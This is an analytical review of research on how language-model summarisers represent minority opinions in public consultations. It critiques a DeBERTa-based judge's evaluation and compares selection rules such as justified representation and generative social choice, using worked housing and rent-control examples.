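Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models as summarisers in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They collected 300 opinions from people in the United States on each of ten questions. Five questions have two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs will be good or bad for the country. The other five are open, such as how AI has changed people's lives.

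To learn how people judge summaries, they had five models write 750 of them and recruited 4,500 new participants as annotators. Each annotator wrote an opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- representativeness, or how far the summary reflects the annotator's own perspective
- informativeness, or how much useful information it provides
- neutrality, or how balanced it is
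- policy approval, or whether the annotator would want policymakers to use it.

Each annotator also compared the summary with a second one. The models had not summarised the annotators' own opinions, so a low rating for representativeness can mean that nobody in the input held the annotator's view, rather than that the summary left it out.

### How the judge learned to rate summaries

Comparing every summary with every opinion would take too many annotators, so Zhu and colleagues trained a judge on 3,600 of the annotations. The judge, a small language model called DeBERTa, reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's four scores on a scale from 0 to 1. One point on the annotators' five-point scale corresponds to 0.125 on the judge's scale, which also covers the comparisons.

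On the other 900 annotations, the judge's representativeness scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human scores. GPT-5, with five example ratings in its prompt, reached 0.37. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the judge's correlation fell to 0.20. The 0.47 may be too high because Zhu and colleagues split the data by annotation. Each summary had six annotators, so nearly every summary in the test set had also appeared in training with a different annotator's rating.

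The judge also ranked the five summarising models. Its ranking on representativeness correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, but a random order of five models would correlate at least that strongly about one time in six.

### Two definitions of a minority opinion

To study minorities more closely, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on AI, and defined a minority opinion in two ways. Under the first definition, an opinion was in the minority if the participant thought it differed from that of most people in the country. For the second, an algorithm converted each opinion into a vector and grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by theme. It then marked as minority opinions the 10% in each group that were most isolated from their neighbours.

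The table shows how much lower the judge's representativeness scores were for minority opinions, with the equivalent on the five-point scale in brackets.

| Who counts as the minority | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who think their view is unusual | up to 0.08 (0.64 points) | about 0.02 (0.16 points) |
| People whose text is unusual | 0.03 (0.24 points) | 0.04 (0.32 points) |

With the second definition, the average gap across the ten original questions was 0.036. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of 0.001, so the minority's small size doesn't explain the result.

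Fewer than 10% of the opinions that met at least one of the two definitions met both. One participant with an unusual text uses AI for help with fermenting kombucha, which a summary of 1,000 opinions could reasonably leave out. Another participant, who felt in the minority, wrote that judging the tariffs would take more data, a view that may be quite common.

Neither definition captures a minority value position. The second comes closer, because on tariffs it picks out people whose reasoning is unusual for their side. But it misses anyone on the less popular side who gives that side's usual reason. Zhu and colleagues recorded everyone's stance on tariffs, so they could have compared the smaller side with the larger one directly, but they report no such comparison.

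### What a low score means

Suppose that 300 residents comment on housing, and 12 of them want looser zoning because it would add homes sooner. Three invented summaries could treat the 12 very differently:

- The first doesn't mention zoning.
- The second says, "Some residents hope the city will keep other options in mind."
- The third says, "About 4% of residents oppose rent control because they expect looser zoning to add homes sooner."

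Suppose 12 of 300 participants share a minority view, and everyone rates three summaries of the consultation. The first summary omits the minority view, the second softens it until nothing is left, and the third reports it fairly but briefly. The 12 might give all three a low score, because they are asked how far each summary reflects their perspective, and even the third is mostly about other people's. To close the gap between their ratings and those of the other 288, a summary would have to give the 12 far more space than their numbers justify. A fair summary should therefore produce some gap, and the comparison with random groups can't distinguish that gap from one caused by suppression.

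Annotators could separate the three cases by marking the sentence that reports the minority's view, if there is one, and noting whether it gives their reason. Counting claims by type would also show which kinds of reasons a summary leaves out. *DOCKET* (2026) made this count for new comments that language models wrote on proposed US regulations, not for summaries. It found that 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments, and only 0.8% came from personal experience.

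### Whether the judge favours the majority

The judge learned from individual ratings, each paired with the rater's own opinion, so it did not simply learn what the average person likes. But training minimises the average error over all annotations, most of which come from people with common opinions, and few examples included a summary that covers a rare view. The judge may have learned to give unusual opinions a low score whatever the summary contains. This would have worked well in training, because an unusual opinion that was not in the input would usually be missing from the summary too.

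Across the ten questions, the average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every summariser, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bias is universal. But these models differ greatly in ability, so one would expect some to be much better than others at including rare views. Their gaps could be so similar because the same judge scored all of them.

One could test this by scoring the minority opinions against summaries that state them outright. If the gap remained, it would come from the judge. Having the 2,000 participants rate the summaries would have been a better test, because the gaps in the table are based entirely on the judge's predictions.

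Summaries may still underrepresent minority views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summarisers suppressed minority viewpoints even when their summaries were similar in meaning. It also describes a partial remedy, in which the model works out how common each opinion is before writing the summary. This can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models but is less reliable in smaller ones.

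### The number and order of opinions

The summaries' average score across all four dimensions rose as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then stayed flat up to 300. Zhu and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that models make poor use of larger inputs. The earlier rise is more puzzling, because a model can easily report ten opinions one by one, so the smallest inputs should produce the most representative summaries. The judge's scores may depend more on whether a summary is broad and informative than on whether it covers any particular opinion.

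The average could also stay flat while rare views are increasingly lost, since most new opinions probably repeat old ones. If so, the gap between minority and majority opinions should widen as the input grows. For unusual texts, the gap was about the same with 1,000 opinions as with 300, so either rare views fare no worse in large consultations or the judge can't detect that they do.

The paper's introduction lists order bias among the weaknesses it identifies, but its appendix reports none. GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, and the scores showed no consistent trend from the start of a list to the end. This is weak evidence against order bias if the judge's scores barely depend on whether a summary covers a given opinion. A more sensitive test would move the same minority opinion from the top of the list to the bottom and have people look for it in both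 summaries.

### Justified representation

Selecting participants' own statements avoids the problem of softened wording. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write short statements and vote on other people's, and an algorithm then chooses a few to show to everyone or pass on to officials. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies justified representation, a rule from the theory of committee elections, to this choice. Under this rule, if n people vote and k statements are chosen, any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves a chosen one.

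With 100 people and five places, the guarantee covers only groups of at least 20. Suppose 85 residents approve every statement in favour of rent control, and the other 15 approve only a statement in favour of looser zoning. All five places can go to rent control without breaking the rule, so the 15 could get none. They would be guaranteed a place only if there were at least seven places, since 100/7 is about 14.3.

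Anyone with the table of votes can check the rule. For each statement that was not chosen, they count the people who approve it but none of the chosen statements. The selection passes if every count is below n/k.

The guarantee is modest even for groups above the threshold, because only one member has to approve a chosen statement. If 20 residents want looser zoning and one of them also approves a chosen statement about faster permits, the other 19 may approve none of the chosen statements. Revel and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the usual algorithms rarely produce such results. When they applied the rule to comments on campus protests, more people approved at least one of the selected comments.

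Many platforms use bridging, which favours comments that opposing groups both approve. Without the justified representation rule, bridging can leave out groups of users who agree with each other. Revel and colleagues give an example with six users, three from each of two camps, and a platform that selects three comments. The three comments with the broadest appeal across the camps all satisfy the same two moderate users. The other four users form two pairs, each with a comment that both members approve. Neither pair's comment is selected, although each pair is large enough to have a claim under justified representation.

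### The balanced version

A selection can satisfy the rule and still be badly out of proportion. Suppose three statements are chosen to represent three people. Two people approve statements A and A′, and the third approves B and B′. Choosing A, B and B′ includes something everyone approves, but gives two of the three places to one person's statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives this example in its appendix and proposes a balanced version of the rule.

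Balanced justified representation assigns each person to one chosen statement, with about n/k people per statement. No group of at least n/k people may all rate some statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below that level. In the example, one of the first two people has to be assigned to B or B′. Since n/k is 1, that person alone is a large enough group for the selection to fail.

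The balanced rule doesn't lower the threshold, so the 15 opponents in the housing example still have no claim to a place, and the rule now assigns them to statements supporting rent control. An official who takes each of the five statements to represent 20 residents would conclude that all 100 want rent control.

### Letting a model write the statements

Generative social choice combines the two approaches. A language model writes new statements, and an algorithm decides which of them to include. The model has to predict how much a person would like a given statement, and to write a statement that a group of a given size would like. For 100 people and five places, the procedure is:

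1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. The algorithm assigns the statement to the 20 people who like it most, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining people until it has five statements.

Fish and colleagues proved that the result satisfies the balanced rule if the model does both jobs perfectly. However, GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 levels on a seven-level scale.

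In a pilot on abortion policy, the system wrote five statements from the answers of 100 US residents, and another 100 residents rated them. Fish and colleagues then assigned 20 raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 had said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one had rated it below "well". For five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, the figures were 78 and three. The system did better, but much of its success may come from having five different statements and assigning people to the ones they like.

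Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with a shared complaint, using the statements from the single prompt as alternatives. The largest group had five members, who all gave the top rating to a statement that called for criminalising abortion in every case and a lower rating to the statement they were assigned. They may still have liked their assigned statements fairly well. The result doesn't violate the rule, because five is well below the 20 members a group needs to claim a statement of its own.

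A follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also titled *Generative Social Choice*, replaces the fixed number of places with a limit on total length and gives each group a share of the words equal to its share of the people. With 100 people and a 160-word limit, the 15 opponents of rent control would get 24 words, enough for "Loosen the zoning rules instead of capping rents, because that would add new homes sooner." A lone dissenter would get fewer than two words. A group must therefore still reach a minimum size to be represented, but that size now depends on how briefly the group can state its case.

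The follow-up also shows that the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If its predictions can be off by one rating level in either direction, a group's complaint counts only if its members' assigned statements are more than two levels worse than the alternative. No algorithm can achieve a stronger guarantee with predictions this inaccurate. Since nobody can put a firm limit on GPT-4o's errors, the guarantee holds in practice only if those errors stay within the assumed range.

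In tests on drug reviews and suggestions for improving a city, the system's statements averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. GPT-4o assigned these scores, rather than the people who had written the texts. Boehmer and colleagues also report that the 25th percentile of the scores rose, and take this to mean that the system represents minorities well. But a minority of 10% could all have the lowest possible score without affecting that figure.

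### Selection methods compared on real consultations

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared these rules with other methods on Remesh data from six questions about protests, with 105 to 307 participants each. On two controversial questions, more than 20% of participants approved none of five randomly chosen opinions. The table summarises the methods' results on those two questions.

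| Method | What it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Opinions with the most approvals | Represented people no better than random choice, and often chose near-duplicates |
| Bridging | Opinions that all political groups approve | Better than engagement, but usually behind the representation rules |
| Diversity | Opinions that differ in who approves them | Least repetition, and sometimes better than the representation rules when there were more places |
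| Justified representation, plain or balanced | Opinions that large unrepresented groups approve | Large gains with only a few places |
| DiverseBJR, the authors' own method | As in the balanced rule, but avoiding near-duplicates | Usually the fewest people left out with two or three places |

The results were similar for 174 groups of five from the Habermas Machine experiments, where everyone had voted on every opinion. Choosing the most popular opinion left out the fewest people when only one opinion could be selected, but this method left out more people than any other when two or more could be selected.

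The comparison is less informative about minorities than about participants in general. Its main measure, the share of people who approve none of the chosen opinions, doesn't distinguish isolated individuals from a united minority. Hafid and colleagues also calculate this share for each of five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative, but report the median so that a single outlying group can't dominate. The two worst-served groups could lose all representation without changing the median.

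Another weakness is that Remesh participants vote on only a few opinions, and a model infers their other votes. If the model wrongly infers that a dissenter approves a popular opinion, the dissenter counts as represented, because the guarantee applies to the inferred votes rather than the person's views.

### A guarantee with a threshold, or a text without one

A selection rule protects groups above the threshold, and anyone can check afterwards whether it was followed, which is not possible with a summary. The rule offers nothing to smaller groups, but other goals can help them. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes one, which is to give as many participants as possible at least one idea they approve. In the housing example, the 15 would get a place under this goal because a fifth statement for rent control would satisfy nobody new. But if there were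 more such groups than places, the smallest would still be left out.

A summary can include a view without a minimum number of supporters. It can report in a single clause what 15 people think, or even one, and say how many share the view. But it can also omit the view or the count, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell what is missing. DelibTrace showed that a discussion can lose much of the factual evidence behind a position without any visible gap, and the same can happen in a summary.

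Selection also protects positions better than values, because votes don't record people's reasons. A selected statement may include its author's reason, but other people may approve it for different reasons. A summary could list each reason and how common it is.

Checking the output with participants would make either method safer. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the model's, and adopting the model's only if the votes reveal no group with a valid complaint. A city could check a summary in a similar way by asking each resident to point to the sentence that gives their view and the reason for it. If several residents with the same view found no such sentence, the city could add one. It could set the threshold much lower than 20%, since an extra sentence takes up little space.
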